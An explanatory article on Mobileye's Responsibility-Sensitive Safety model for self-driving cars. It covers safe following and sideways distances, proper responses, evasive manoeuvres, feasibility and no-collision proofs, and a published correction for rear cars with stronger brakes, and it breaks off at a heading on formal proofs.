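# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a driving rule that a self-driving car can always obey

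## Why "never collide" cannot be required, and what RSS requires instead

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of safe driving for self-driving cars. It defines when the gap between two road users becomes dangerous and what each must then do. The model comes from Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies carmakers with cameras, chips and software for driver assistance. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed it as a standard that regulators and other manufacturers could adopt, whatever software a car runs.

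Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start with a car in the middle lane of a busy highway, with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. If it brakes, the car behind may hit it. If it speeds up, it gets closer to the car ahead. If it steers left or right, it runs into the car on that side, and if it holds its course, another car may swerve into it. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time, and this car has no such action. Banning cars from getting into that position would not help, because it arises on every highway with more than two lanes, and a car that obeyed the ban would have to stay parked.

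Engineers distinguish goals, such as a short journey or a smooth ride, which can be traded off against each other, from hard constraints, which must hold at every moment regardless of any gain elsewhere. A set of hard constraints is feasible if at least one available action satisfies all of them. If "never collide", in the sense of absolute safety, is a hard constraint on the boxed-in car (the ego car, to use the field's name for the self-driving car under judgement), no combination of steering, throttle and brake satisfies it. This happens even when traffic is flowing normally and nobody is misbehaving, because the constraint depends on what the neighbouring cars *might* do. Since every available action breaks the rule, it provides no basis for choosing a sensible action over a reckless one.

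One alternative to a hard constraint is to require only a low accident rate, which a company would demonstrate by driving a great many miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think this is hopeless. They put the human record at one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and they suppose that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, a target they take from air bags and aviation. That means one fatal accident per billion hours, and at 30 miles an hour, a billion hours of testing is 30 billion miles. Even a clean record over that distance would not be conclusive. They prove that a car with a probability p of an accident in each hour has at least a 14% chance of completing 1/p hours of testing without one (about 37% when p is small), which is the same result a car that never crashes would get. The testing would also have to start again whenever the planning code changed. They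 don't think simulation solves the problem, because a simulator that predicts the results of one driving policy well may fail to model how human drivers react when another policy confuses them with an odd manoeuvre.

The arithmetic is sound, but the argument depends heavily on the target of being a thousand times safer than human drivers. A car that only has to match human drivers would need about 30 million miles of testing by the same calculation, which a large fleet can drive. The objection about code changes is harder to answer, and it is the better reason to want a rule that someone can check by reasoning.

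### The replacement requirement

What happens to the ego car depends on everyone around it, so RSS sets requirements only for what the car itself controls, which is how it brakes, accelerates and steers. The car must keep defined gaps, lengthwise and sideways. When both gaps to another road user are too small at once, RSS classes the situation as dangerous, and the car must carry out a "proper response" that limits its acceleration and steering. After a short response time, this usually means braking or ending a sideways drift towards the other car. The required gaps are calculated from the speeds, the response time, and the braking and acceleration that each side may assume of the other.

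For the boxed-in car, this means leaving enough room to stop if the car ahead brakes hard, and not closing in on the cars alongside. Its only duty to the car behind is not to brake harder than an agreed maximum; it doesn't have to speed up for a tailgater. It can do all of this at once whatever its neighbours do, though one of them can still hit it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the car never to cause an accident and to be cautious enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. "Reasonable" comes from tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. Under its duty of care, people must take reasonable care when their acts could hurt someone, and courts work out over the years what that means. A driver who prepared for the worst from everyone could not drive at all, so drivers rely on reasonable assumptions, for instance that the car in front won't brake harder than a certain rate.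 The RSS formulas include such assumptions as explicit numbers, which the inventors of RSS think regulators should set. They present RSS as one interpretation of the duty of care.

They build it from five informal rules:

1. *Do not hit someone from behind.* The ego car keeps a gap long enough to stop in, even if the car ahead suddenly brakes. A formula takes the place of the learner driver's two-second rule.
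2. *Do not cut in recklessly.* Sideways gaps have a minimum too, with an allowance for the slight weaving that all cars do within their lanes.
3. *Right of way is given, not taken.* A green light does not entitle the ego car to drive into someone who is stuck in the junction.
4. *Be careful where visibility is limited.* How careful depends on the place. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) contrasts a main thoroughfare, where a car need not expect pedestrians to jump into the road, with a street near a school, where it must.
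5. *If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must.* Suppose the car in front swerves and exposes an object too close to stop for. If the next lane is free, the ego car has to use it.

The last rule requires the car to take evasive action when another road user misbehaves and the collision can be avoided. Without this rule, a car that had kept its distance and held its lane could let another vehicle drift into it and still count as having behaved properly.

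Mobileye's accounts differ on how far that duty extends. The 2019 explainer limits it to escapes that are safe and legal. *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017) allows the car to cross a solid line to escape a collision, and Mobileye's RSS page, online in August 2026, also lets it break rules about lane lines and shoulders. The original paper uses the phrase "legal" evasive manoeuvre, but "legal" there means that the manoeuvre stays within RSS's own limits on acceleration, including those that protect every other road user. The definition does not mention traffic law.

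The condition that the ego car not cause another accident is a hard constraint, so the car may not choose a light collision to escape a heavy one. Shashua defends this by arguing that any estimate of severity could miss something important, such as a baby in the back seat of the car that seemed less harmful to hit. He adds that society could decide otherwise and that the model could accommodate the change.

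### Sound, useful and verifiable

The five rules are too vague to apply until someone defines "recklessly" and "careful", and many definitions would fit them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set three goals for their definitions.

The definitions should be *sound*, meaning that they agree with how people already interpret the duty of care. They should also be *useful*, meaning that a car which follows them can drive with some agility and does not block traffic or confuse the humans around it. For example, the rule that a careful driver never affects anyone else is not useful, because a car could then change lanes only if the gap were so large that everyone else could carry on exactly as before. In dense traffic, it would wait a very long time for such a gap.

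The remaining goal is for the definitions to be *efficiently verifiable*, meaning that someone can prove that a given car follows them. The obstacle is "butterfly effects", where an innocent-looking action starts a chain of other actions that leads much later to an accident that is the car's fault. If such chains were possible, checking one lane change could mean tracing every future that might follow from it. RSS therefore uses definitions that allow a proof by induction. If a car starts from a safe moment and behaves properly, it reaches the next safe moment without a collision, so it only needs to check its current situation.

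Mobileye also had commercial reasons for wanting a useful and verifiable model, since it hoped to serve millions of cars without validating the model again after each change. The driverless part of that plan is running late. Mobileye (2025) was preparing to commercialise driverless robotaxis from 2026, but in October 2026 its outgoing chief executive, Shashua, still called "driver-out performance" a critical milestone, according to *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3* (Globes, 2026). *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company's own service is due to open in a US city in 2027. Mobileye's RSS page still presents the five rules as the way its cars should drive, and it points to a Chinese industry standard based on RSS.

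### Three claims behind one guarantee

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that, as far as planning is concerned, their model guarantees that the self-driving car will not cause accidents. People who repeat this guarantee tend to confuse three claims that have different justifications.

**A compliant response always exists.** At every moment, the ego car can take an action that satisfies all the proper-response limits then in force, towards all other road users together. "Never collide" lacked this guarantee. Each limit restricts the car's movement along or across its own route, and braking within that route can meet them all. This is true however badly other people drive, but it does not guarantee that they won't hit the car.

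**If all road users respond properly and all the assumptions hold, there are no collisions.** This is the no-collision theorem. One of the assumptions is that nobody brakes harder than the agreed maximum. The theorem's inventors call it "utopia", but confusingly they use the same word for the impossible promise that a self-driving car will never be in an accident. Roads with human drivers don't meet the theorem's conditions, but it is still useful there because it implies that when two cars collide, at least one of them broke the rules or one of the assumptions failed.

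**A compliant car is not "responsible" for a collision.** In RSS, a road user is responsible for a collision if it failed to carry out the proper response beforehand. A compliant car is one that did carry it out. So the claim is true by definition, and no fact about roads, brakes or drivers could make it false. (Responsibility in this sense is also distinct from legal liability, which courts decide.)

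A rule that drivers can always obey, and that never holds an obedient driver responsible for a collision, does not necessarily prevent collisions. Suppose the proper response to any dangerous situation were to sound the horn, and drivers were responsible for a collision only if they failed to do so. Any car with a working horn could comply and never be responsible, but cars could still collide even if all of them complied. RSS shares these two properties with the horn rule, but it also has a theorem that no collisions occur if every car complies. Even all three properties are not enough, since the rule "never leave your parking space" has them and makes the car useless. Usefulness therefore has to be a separate goal.

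Whether the definition assigns responsibility correctly is then a question of soundness, which no theorem can answer. Shashua accepts this. He rejects the idea that RSS exists to make manufacturers immune to liability, and says a critic would have to find an accident in which the blame assigned under RSS differs from common sense. Mobileye had found none, even after working through the US road-safety regulator's typology of 6 million crashes, which has 37 scenarios and covers 99.4% of the crashes.

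This is some evidence, but Mobileye was checking its own model, and fitting 37 types of crash into a framework is a much weaker test than comparing, crash by crash, how it assigns blame with how judges or bystanders do. The original paper also shows how easily a plausible definition goes wrong. It first defines the responsible car as the one that hits another from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then consider two cars climbing a hill slowly. The front one slows down and rolls back into the other. The rear car has technically hit the front one from behind, but hardly anyone would blame it, so they revise the definition. Shashua expects further revisions as new cases turn up.

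A larger gap in the test is that it considers only blame. Shashua grants that human judgement includes avoiding accidents as well as avoiding blame for them, and the fifth rule partly addresses this. But if common sense would excuse the ego car for a collision, that collision is not a counterexample by Shashua's standard, even if a more careful driver would have foreseen and avoided it.

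## Defining a dangerous situation and the proper response

The first of the five rules is not to hit someone from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn this rule into a safe distance by considering the worst case that their assumptions allow. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it is allowed to. The rear car is speeding up, continues to do so until it reacts, and then brakes only as hard as it is required to. The safe distance is the smallest gap that prevents a collision in this case.

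### The safe following distance

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives example values of 0.3 seconds for the response time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, and 4 m/s² and 8 m/s² for the braking of the rear and front cars, respectively.

During the response time, the rear car covers 9 metres at its starting speed, plus another 9 centimetres because it is accelerating. It then brakes from 30.6 m/s. A car that brakes at a constant rate averages half its initial braking speed on the way to a stop, so its stopping distance is that initial speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate. The rear car therefore travels 117 metres while braking and 126 metres in total.

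By the same calculation, the front car travels 56 metres before it stops, and the rear car can use that stretch of road too. This leaves a safe distance of about 70 metres, or 2.3 seconds at this speed.

In symbols, the road that the rear car uses before it stops is

S(v) = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b)

and the safe following distance is

d = S(v) − u² / (2B)

or zero if that comes out negative.

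| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | speed of the rear car | 30 m/s |
| u | speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| ρ | response time | 0.3 s |
| a | the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | the least it must brake afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| B | the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car | 8 m/s² |
| S(v) | road the rear car uses before it stops | 126 m |
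| d | safe following distance | 70 m |

The result agrees with the "2 to 3 seconds" that new drivers learn, according to Mobileye, but only at similar speeds. At 10 m/s, the formula gives 10.9 metres, or 1.1 seconds, because stopping distances grow with the square of the speed.

The response time accounts for only about 14 of the 70 metres: the rear car covers 9 before it brakes, and needs nearly 5 more to stop because it has sped up in the meantime. The other 56 are needed because the rear car may brake at half the rate it has to expect from the car in front. The gap therefore depends much more on the braking rates that regulators choose than on the response time, though each extra tenth of a second still adds about 4.6 metres in this example. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) considers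 cars that send part of their computing to a remote server over a wireless link, which delays their response. While the link is in use, the paper's method checks the car's surroundings against a safe distance calculated with a longer ρ.

Writers also define b differently. In the original paper, it is the least the rear car must brake. Hasuo describes it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, which would leave the car able to brake harder if needed. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes it as the least braking the car is capable of. Under that definition, a car with worn or wet brakes may be unable to brake any harder than b.

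Emergency braking systems in ordinary cars usually use the time to collision, the gap divided by the difference in speed. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, show that this measure ignores the possibility that the front car will brake. A car doing 10 m/s, three centimetres behind a car doing 9.99 m/s, is three seconds away from a collision, so a system that brakes at two seconds does nothing. The RSS distance for these two cars is almost 11 metres. The same paper extends the safe distance to any agreed pattern of braking, including one that builds up smoothly to avoid jolting a human driver. A gap is then safe if both cars can follow their patterns to a standstill without touching.

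### Where the formula holds

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it does not by itself rule out a collision before then. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule this out for the case where b is smaller than B. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

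This argument fails if the rear car has the better brakes. Koopman and colleagues point out that the calculated positions of the two cars could then overlap during braking, even though the rear car comes to rest behind the front one. Suppose the rear car is doing 35 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is doing 30 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The original formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the cars need more than 7 metres. Koopman and colleagues correct this by also calculating the gap needed at the moment when the speeds match, and taking the larger of the two results. Regulators could easily run into this case, since the original paper suggests a higher b for robotic cars than for human drivers.

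The formula is exact when b is smaller than B. Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used a theorem prover, a program for building and checking formal proofs, to show in *Slow Down, Move Over* that cars that keep this distance and respond properly do not collide. They also showed that any smaller gap would permit a collision.

Hasuo restates the rule as a condition and a control strategy, called the proper response. The condition, here that the gap is larger than d, depends only on present positions and speeds, so the car can check it immediately. The proper response here is to brake at b after at most ρ seconds. The pair qualifies as a safety rule if a car that starts the proper response while the condition is true will not collide. Once this is proved, as it ideally should be, checking the condition now is enough to establish that the car can avoid a later collision. Hasuo also requires the proper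 response to respect the five principles, since other drivers count on that when they plan their own movements. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) applies the same format to the spacing of aircraft in urban air corridors.

The guarantee covers only a car that starts to respond while the condition still holds. A car that no longer has a safe gap, through its own fault or somebody else's, can brake in the same way and still crash.

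### Oncoming cars

"Front" and "rear" mean nothing for two cars that are heading towards each other. Both have to stop, so there is no stopping distance to subtract, and the safe distance is the sum

d = S(v₁) + S(v₂)

With the example values, two cars driving toward each other at 30 m/s each need 252 metres between them. The original paper uses a separate braking rate for the car that is in its own lane. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which studies the US regulator's 37 crash types, sets this rate lower than the other car's, because a driver on the wrong side of the road, for instance to overtake, should bear more of the burden. The lower rate makes the required gap longer. Strauss and Mitsch proved that the oncoming formula is also safe and minimal, using the same braking rate for both cars.

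Whether a car is "oncoming" depends on the direction in which it moves along the lane. If a car rolls back down a hill towards the one behind it, the two cars are approaching each other and both have a duty to brake. The same applies to a car that reverses fast into a parking space.

### The sideways gap

Sideways distances follow the same pattern. Each car may accelerate towards the other during the response time and must then brake its sideways movement, and the two must end up at least a margin μ apart. If they are drifting towards each other at speeds s₁ and s₂, the safe distance is

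d = μ + S(s₁) + S(s₂)

where S now uses limits on sideways acceleration and braking. The measurement runs between the nearest points of the two vehicles, so a trailer or an open door counts.

A car can stand still lengthwise for as long as it likes, but no moving car keeps its sideways speed at exactly zero. If the rule told drivers to bring it to zero, nobody could comply. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore define a sideways velocity that ignores small wobbles. They take the car's present position in the lane and look ahead to the moment when it is μ/2 away on either side. If the car passes through its starting position again before then, its sideways velocity counts as zero. (μ is thus a distance, although Dehler and colleagues describe it as a velocity.)

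Taken literally, this definition breaks Hasuo's requirement that the condition concern only the present, because it depends on whether the car will drift back later. An investigator can apply it to a recording after a crash, but a car in traffic has to estimate. The proof for the sideways gap is also weaker than the one for the lengthwise gap. The original paper omits it as straightforward, and Strauss and Mitsch left the sideways case for future work because a car can reverse its sideways direction without stopping to change gear.

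"Sideways" means across the lane, so a car that follows a bend is not moving sideways. The original paper measures sideways position in lane widths, so a car that stays at the edge of a widening lane isn't moving sideways either. This was awkward for the programmers at Intel, the chipmaker that bought Mobileye in 2017. Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization*, which documents an open-source RSS library, points out that the same sideways acceleration is twice as large in a two-metre lane as in a four-metre one when measured in lane widths. The formulas need a constant acceleration, so the library merges all the lanes between two cars into one stretch of road measured in metres. It also assumes the least favourable position for each car, which makes the driving somewhat more cautious.

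Intel's *Parameter Discussion* notes that the sideways limits must also let a car pass another one in the next lane. If the limit on sideways acceleration were too high, two cars in the middle of their own lanes would count as too close.

### When both gaps are unsafe

Two cars driving side by side have no lengthwise gap, and a car in a queue has no sideways gap to the one in front. Neither situation is dangerous in itself, because cars collide only if both gaps close at once. RSS therefore defines a situation as dangerous only when both gaps are unsafe, since otherwise no car could overtake another.

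The *danger threshold* is the start of the current unbroken period in which both gaps have been unsafe. The response time starts at this moment.

The threshold also determines what the cars must do. Just before it, one gap was still safe and kept the cars apart, and the proper response protects that gap. If the lengthwise gap became unsafe last, the cars were already in line and got too close, so the response is to brake. If the sideways gap became unsafe last, the cars were already alongside each other or nearly so, and at least one drifted over, so the response is to stop moving sideways. Intel's library applies this by storing the last state that was not dangerous for each pair of vehicles.

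| Gap that failed last | Who must act | During the response time | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthwise, same direction | Rear car | Accelerate at no more than a | Brake at b or harder until the gap is safe or the car has stopped |
| Lengthwise, same direction | Front car | Brake no harder than B | Brake no harder than B until the gap is safe |
| Lengthwise, oncoming | Both cars | Accelerate at no more than a | Brake to a full stop, each at its own minimum rate or harder |
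| Sideways | Both cars | Stay within the limit on sideways acceleration | Brake the sideways movement to zero, then don't move towards the other car |

These limits are the *basic proper response*. They apply separately to each pair of road users, and a car can always obey all of them together.

### A reckless cut-in

Suppose the ego car is travelling at 30 m/s, and another car is 10 metres ahead in the next lane at the same speed. The lengthwise gap is 60 metres shorter than the safe distance and may have been for several minutes. This is normal on a motorway, and the situation is not dangerous as long as the sideways gap is safe.

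The other car now starts to move over at 1 m/s. Assume a sideways acceleration limit of 0.2 m/s², sideways braking of 0.8 m/s² and a margin μ of 20 centimetres. The safe sideways distance is then about 1.2 metres. When the sideways gap falls below that, both gaps are unsafe and the cars have reached the danger threshold. The sideways gap became unsafe last, so the merging car has 0.3 seconds before it must brake its sideways movement. If it does, it stops drifting with at least 20 centimetres left between the cars. The ego car isn't moving sideways, so it can comply by holding its lane.

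If the merging car had been 80 metres ahead, moving over would have caused no danger, because the lengthwise gap would have been safe throughout. If that gap had then shrunk below 70 metres, it would have been the last to become unsafe, and the ego car, now the rear car, would have had to brake. This gives "recklessly" in the second rule an exact meaning. A cut-in is reckless if the lengthwise gap is already too short when the sideways gap becomes unsafe, and the merging car keeps closing the sideways gap.

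But suppose the merging car breaks the rule and ends up in the ego car's lane, still 10 metres ahead, while the ego car has obeyed the rule throughout. The danger has continued without a break since the threshold, so the sideways response still applies. The basic rule does not require the ego car to slow down, or even forbid it to accelerate towards the other car. The ego car could follow at 10 metres for the next hour and run into the other car the first time that car brakes. Under the basic rule alone, only the merging car would be responsible.

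### The evasive manoeuvre

The fifth rule, which calls for evasive action, closes this gap. Formally, the ego car must perform an *evasive manoeuvre* when the situation is dangerous, the other road user has failed to make its proper response since the danger threshold, and a legal manoeuvre is available. This duty adds to the basic proper response.

An evasive manoeuvre is a plan for the ego car's lengthwise and sideways position over a set period. The ego car must not hit the other car during that period, and the situation must no longer be dangerous by the end. RSS calls the manoeuvre legal if its opening accelerations respect the basic proper response towards every other road user and its later ones stay within the usual bounds, such as the maximum braking rate B. The ego car may choose any legal manoeuvre.

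To check a plan, the ego car must predict what the other car will do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a "naive prediction", in which the other car keeps its present acceleration, both lengthwise and sideways. If the other car is slowing down, it keeps slowing until it stops, then stays there. The ego car doesn't have to guess the other driver's intentions to make this prediction.

In the example, the duty begins once the merging car has used up its 0.3 seconds and is still drifting. The ego car can brake, move away sideways or do both. If the other car holds its speed, gentle braking at 2 m/s² for about three and a half seconds is enough, because the ego car is then doing about 23 m/s at a safe distance of 22 metres behind a faster car. Mobileye calls this "minimal evasive effort" and asks only for moderate braking from a car that has been cut off. An ego car that could have done this and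 did not has not made its own proper response, so it shares the responsibility for any collision.

The clause offers less protection than the distance formulas, which allow for the hardest braking that the front car may do. The clause relies on a naive prediction that the other car will not change its behaviour. If the merging car brakes hard while the ego car is still dropping back, the ego car may hit it despite responding properly. Requiring the ego car to allow for the worst case would hardly help, because from 10 metres behind there may be no manoeuvre that does so. The prediction can also be plainly wrong. For example, it implies that a car changing lanes at a steady sideways speed will continue across the next lane and off the road. The ego car therefore has to keep replanning until the danger ends.

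The ego car also has to keep checking its duties to other road users. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that legal manoeuvres would not cause another accident, but their definition checks the car's limits towards other road users only at the first instant of the plan. A swerve that is harmless when it starts can take the car towards a third vehicle a second later, and only a new check at that point would stop it.

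The trigger is also narrow, because it requires misbehaviour by another road user. On a strict reading, this excludes Mobileye's example for the fifth rule, in which the car in front swerves and exposes an object in the road, since the object is not a misbehaving road user. Common sense and the informal rule both call for the ego car to steer into the free lane, but this part of the formal definition does not require it.

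Intel's library omits evasive manoeuvres. According to its documentation, the library cannot predict how the situation will develop and has no information about which areas are free to drive in, so an evasive manoeuvre could take the car into an obstacle or off the road. The library only restricts movement in the dangerous direction, and the driving software can still find a better escape. After the cut-in, a car that relied on the library alone would hold its lane and might stay 10 metres behind the other car, unless the rest of its software applied the brakes.

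## Proving that a compliant response always exists

RSS sets limits separately for each pair of road users, so a car in dense traffic may have to obey half a dozen at once. "Never collide" failed as a hard constraint because no available action satisfied it. RSS would fail in the same way if the limit towards one neighbour ruled out every action that the limit towards another allowed. The no-collision theorem would still be true, but it would be useless because it applies only if every car complies, which would be impossible.

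### Ceilings and floors

Suppose the ego car is too close to the car in front and its response time has passed. With the example values, it must brake at 4 m/s² or harder, so its acceleration may be at most −4 m/s². An oncoming car now pulls out to overtake and enters the ego car's lane, too close for safety. For the first 0.3 seconds, the rule for this car limits the ego car's acceleration to at most 2 m/s². Both are upper limits, so the ego car obeys both by obeying the lower one. Any number of cars ahead can add upper limits without causing a conflict, because obeying the lowest limit obeys them all.

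The ego car uses what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a "star-shape" calculation. It works out its limit towards each neighbour separately and then obeys the strictest one. With ten neighbours, it does ten short calculations and never has to work out how the neighbours affect each other.

Because of the cars behind it, the ego car may not brake harder than 8 m/s², so its acceleration must be at least −8 m/s². Any acceleration from −8 to −4 m/s² then satisfies all the limits, however many other cars there are. This range exists only because the maximum braking RSS permits (8 m/s²) is greater than the minimum it requires (4 m/s²).

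The sideways limits work in a similar way. Suppose the ego car is drifting to the right with a car too close on each side. The rules for both neighbours require it to brake its drift. Once the drift has stopped, it may not move towards either car, so it complies by holding its sideways position. A real car can do this because RSS ignores small wobbles.

The original definition, however, contains a slip if it is read literally. It requires the left-hand car of any pair to accelerate to the left, and the right-hand car to accelerate to the right, until its sideways velocity is zero. A drifting car with a neighbour on each side is the left-hand car of one pair and the right-hand car of the other, so it would have to accelerate in both directions at once. The paper's explanations describe *braking* the sideways movement, and on that reading the car has to take the same action for both neighbours.

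Lengthwise and sideways limits do not conflict either. A car can stop drifting sideways while it slows down, as long as its tyres have enough grip for both.

### A duty to speed up

A small change to the rules can break this guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine an extra rule that a car must accelerate slightly, say at 1 m/s² or more, when another approaches fast from behind. This floor is above the ceiling of −4 m/s². If the car in front brakes while a tailgater is closing in, the ego car would have to speed up and slow down at the same time, so no action complies. A car could resolve such conflicts only by considering all the vehicles together, which takes much more computation and would need a different proof.

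The example suggests a test for any proposed addition to RSS. A car that keeps to its own path and brakes at between 4 and 8 m/s² satisfies all the basic limits, so the set of rules stays feasible if that behaviour also satisfies the new rule. It does not satisfy the tailgating rule.

The duty to take evasive action may require the ego car to swerve or speed up, which could conflict with the basic limits. RSS prevents this conflict by applying the duty only when a legal manoeuvre exists, and a legal manoeuvre must begin within the basic limits. Whenever the duty applies, some action therefore satisfies both it and the basic limits. If no such action exists, the car only has to obey the basic limits.

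RSS contains a version of the tailgating rule. Its basic limits never require the ego car to speed up. But if the tailgater has failed to brake, and the ego car could restore a safe gap by speeding up without breaking its other limits, the evasive clause requires it to speed up or carry out another legal manoeuvre.

This reasoning works for one offender at a time. Suppose the ego car is travelling at 15 m/s. A tailgater 10 metres behind, doing 16 m/s, has failed to brake. Another car, also doing 15 m/s, has cut in 5 metres ahead and ignored its duty to stop moving sideways. Speeding up at 2 m/s² for three seconds would restore a safe gap to the tailgater, and it counts as legal because the basic limits towards the car that cut in concern only sideways movement. Braking at 2 m/s² for two seconds would restore a safe gap to the car in front, which is also legal. The definition therefore requires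 the ego car to carry out an evasive manoeuvre for each offender. If there is no room on either side, no single plan can do both, because the other two cars are too close together.

A compliant response is therefore guaranteed to exist for the basic limits, and for the evasive duty towards a single offender. With several offenders, the definition needs to be changed, for instance so that the duty applies only when one manoeuvre deals with all of them. This gap does not affect the no-collision theorem, which assumes that nobody misbehaves, so the evasive duty never arises.

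### What the guarantee depends on

The ego car must be able to brake as hard as the limits require. If ice or a steep descent leaves it with only 3 m/s² of braking, it cannot meet the −4 m/s² ceiling on acceleration, so no available action complies.

The limits must also be defined relative to the ego car's own route. Where two roads merge, the ego car may have one neighbour on each road, and "keep straight" means something different on each. If the response to each neighbour followed that neighbour's road, the ego car might have to steer along two roads at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid this by defining every response as braking along or across the ego car's own route. Similarly, in car parks and other places without lanes, they do not define the response by the other vehicle's position, because a car with a vehicle on each side could not obey a rule such as "steer away from the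 other car".

A safe start also matters because a car that is already in danger can obey the limits and still crash. Suppose a driver switches on the automated system at 30 m/s, only 30 metres behind another car at the same speed. Even if the system brakes at 4 m/s² without any delay, it needs a gap of 56 metres to avoid a collision when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². Under Hasuo's definition of compliance, a proper response counts only if it began while the safety condition was true, so a car that starts in danger cannot become compliant by braking. The original paper begins its proof with stationary cars and forbids a car to move off in a dangerous situation, so the proof does not cover a system that takes over while the car is moving.

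### From one safe moment to the next

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the no-collision theorem by induction, first for a single lane and then for a road with several parallel lanes. The proof considers one pair of cars at a time:

1. Before either car starts to drive, they cannot collide. A car may move off only if the situation is not dangerous, so the moment when the first car does so is a safe one.
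2. Starting from a safe moment, consider the next time that both gaps become unsafe. If this never happens, the cars never collide, because both gaps must become unsafe before the cars can touch.
3. If it does happen, the cars carry out the proper response. One of the gaps was safe until just then, and a safe gap is by definition large enough for the response to prevent a collision. The cars therefore do not touch before either the danger ends or they stop getting closer in the relevant direction.
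4. If the danger has ended, this is the next safe moment, and the argument returns to step 2. If it has not, the proper response forbids the cars to approach each other again in that direction until the situation is safe. Either a safe moment comes or they remain apart indefinitely.

The same argument applies to every pair of cars. To cover the whole road, the proof must also show that each car can carry out its responses to all the others at once, which it does using the ceilings and floors. A further induction extends the theorem to road users who cannot see each other.

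On a single-lane road, a rear car that responds properly will not hit the front car, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B. The front car does not otherwise have to follow RSS. In oncoming and sideways cases, the guarantee requires both cars to respond.

### A follower with better brakes than its leader

Step 3 assumes that the distance formula gives a safe gap, but it may not if the rear car has better brakes than the front car. Koopman and colleagues noticed this problem while simulating braking.

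The formula can fail even when it gives a substantial distance. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and the front car at 20 m/s. The front car brakes at 4 m/s². The rear car accelerates at the usual 2 m/s² for the usual response time of 0.3 seconds, then brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 67.6 metres before stopping and the front car travels 50, so the formula gives a safe distance of 17.6 metres.

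During the response time, the rear car speeds up to 30.6 m/s while the front car slows to 18.8 m/s, and the gap shrinks by 3.3 metres. The rear car is then 11.8 m/s faster. Its braking reduces this difference by 4 m/s every second, so the speeds take almost three more seconds to match, and the gap shrinks by another 17.4 metres. The cars therefore need a gap of 20.7 metres to avoid a collision. With a gap of 17.6 metres, they collide about two seconds after the front car starts to brake, when the rear car is still 5 m/s faster. In a calculation that ignores the collision, the rear car overlaps the front one by up to 3 metres, the front car later moves clear, and they stop bumper to bumper.

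With w for the difference in speed at the end of the response time, the correction by Koopman and colleagues calculates the gap needed when the speeds match as follows:

w = (v − u) + (a + B)ρ

d₂ = (v − u)ρ + ½(a + B)ρ² + w² / (2(b − B))

The safe distance is the larger of d and d₂ if the rear car brakes harder than the front car and is still faster at the end of the response time.

As printed, the correction works only if the front car is still moving when the speeds match. If the front car in the example were doing only 5 m/s, it would stop long before then, but the equation would treat it as if it went on to reverse. The equation would give a gap of 97.5 metres, although the rear car needs only 67.6 metres to stop. The longer gap is safe, but it would keep the ego car needlessly far behind slow traffic.

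The original lemma assumes the opposite order of braking strengths, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention this only in passing in the proof, not in the lemma's statement, so a reader who copied the formula could easily miss it. Hasuo lists the assumption among the parameters and calls it crucial to the proof.

The no-collision theorem can fail if regulators choose values in the wrong order. In the example, both cars respond properly from a gap that is safe according to the formula, but they collide, and neither is responsible under RSS. The verbal definition of a safe distance, as a gap from which the proper response prevents a collision, is still sound, but the formula doesn't calculate that distance correctly.

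This problem is separate from the feasibility of the limits. A compliant response exists only if the ego car's required braking is no harder than its permitted maximum. For the original distance formula to be correct, the ego car's required braking must be weaker than the hardest braking of the car in front. These two conditions are almost identical if every vehicle has the same limits, but one can hold without the other when regulators set different values for different vehicles, such as a high b for robotic cars and a low B for heavy lorries.

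One could avoid the problem by calculating the distance as if the ego car braked no better than the car in front. But in the example, that would increase the gap from 20.7 to 76 metres, so the corrected formula is worth using.

### Formal proofs

A computer can catch an assumption that appears only in the middle of a proof. In a formal proof, the author has to state every assumption, and a program can check each step.

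*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) proposes RSS as a challenge for verification software. It formalizes the rules for a finite number of cars on a straight road, none of which reverses. Each car's position is a function of time, and each car sees the others with a delay of up to ρ. The paper poses five problems. Four are plain and "robust" versions of safety and liveness (roughly, that something desired eventually happens). Because sensors make small errors, a robust proof should also hold for positions close to the measured ones. The fifth problem concerns traffic in which some cars ignore the rules.

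Roohi and colleagues listed nine automatic tools for systems that combine software with physical motion and found that none could express the problems. In the process, they found a couple of inconsistencies in the original paper. They pointed out that a policy must never assign blame to those who follow it and must assign blame to at least one party in every accident. Without the second requirement, a policy that prevented nothing would pass by never assigning blame.

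Later researchers made more progress with theorem provers that let a person guide the proof.

#### The KeYmaera X proof

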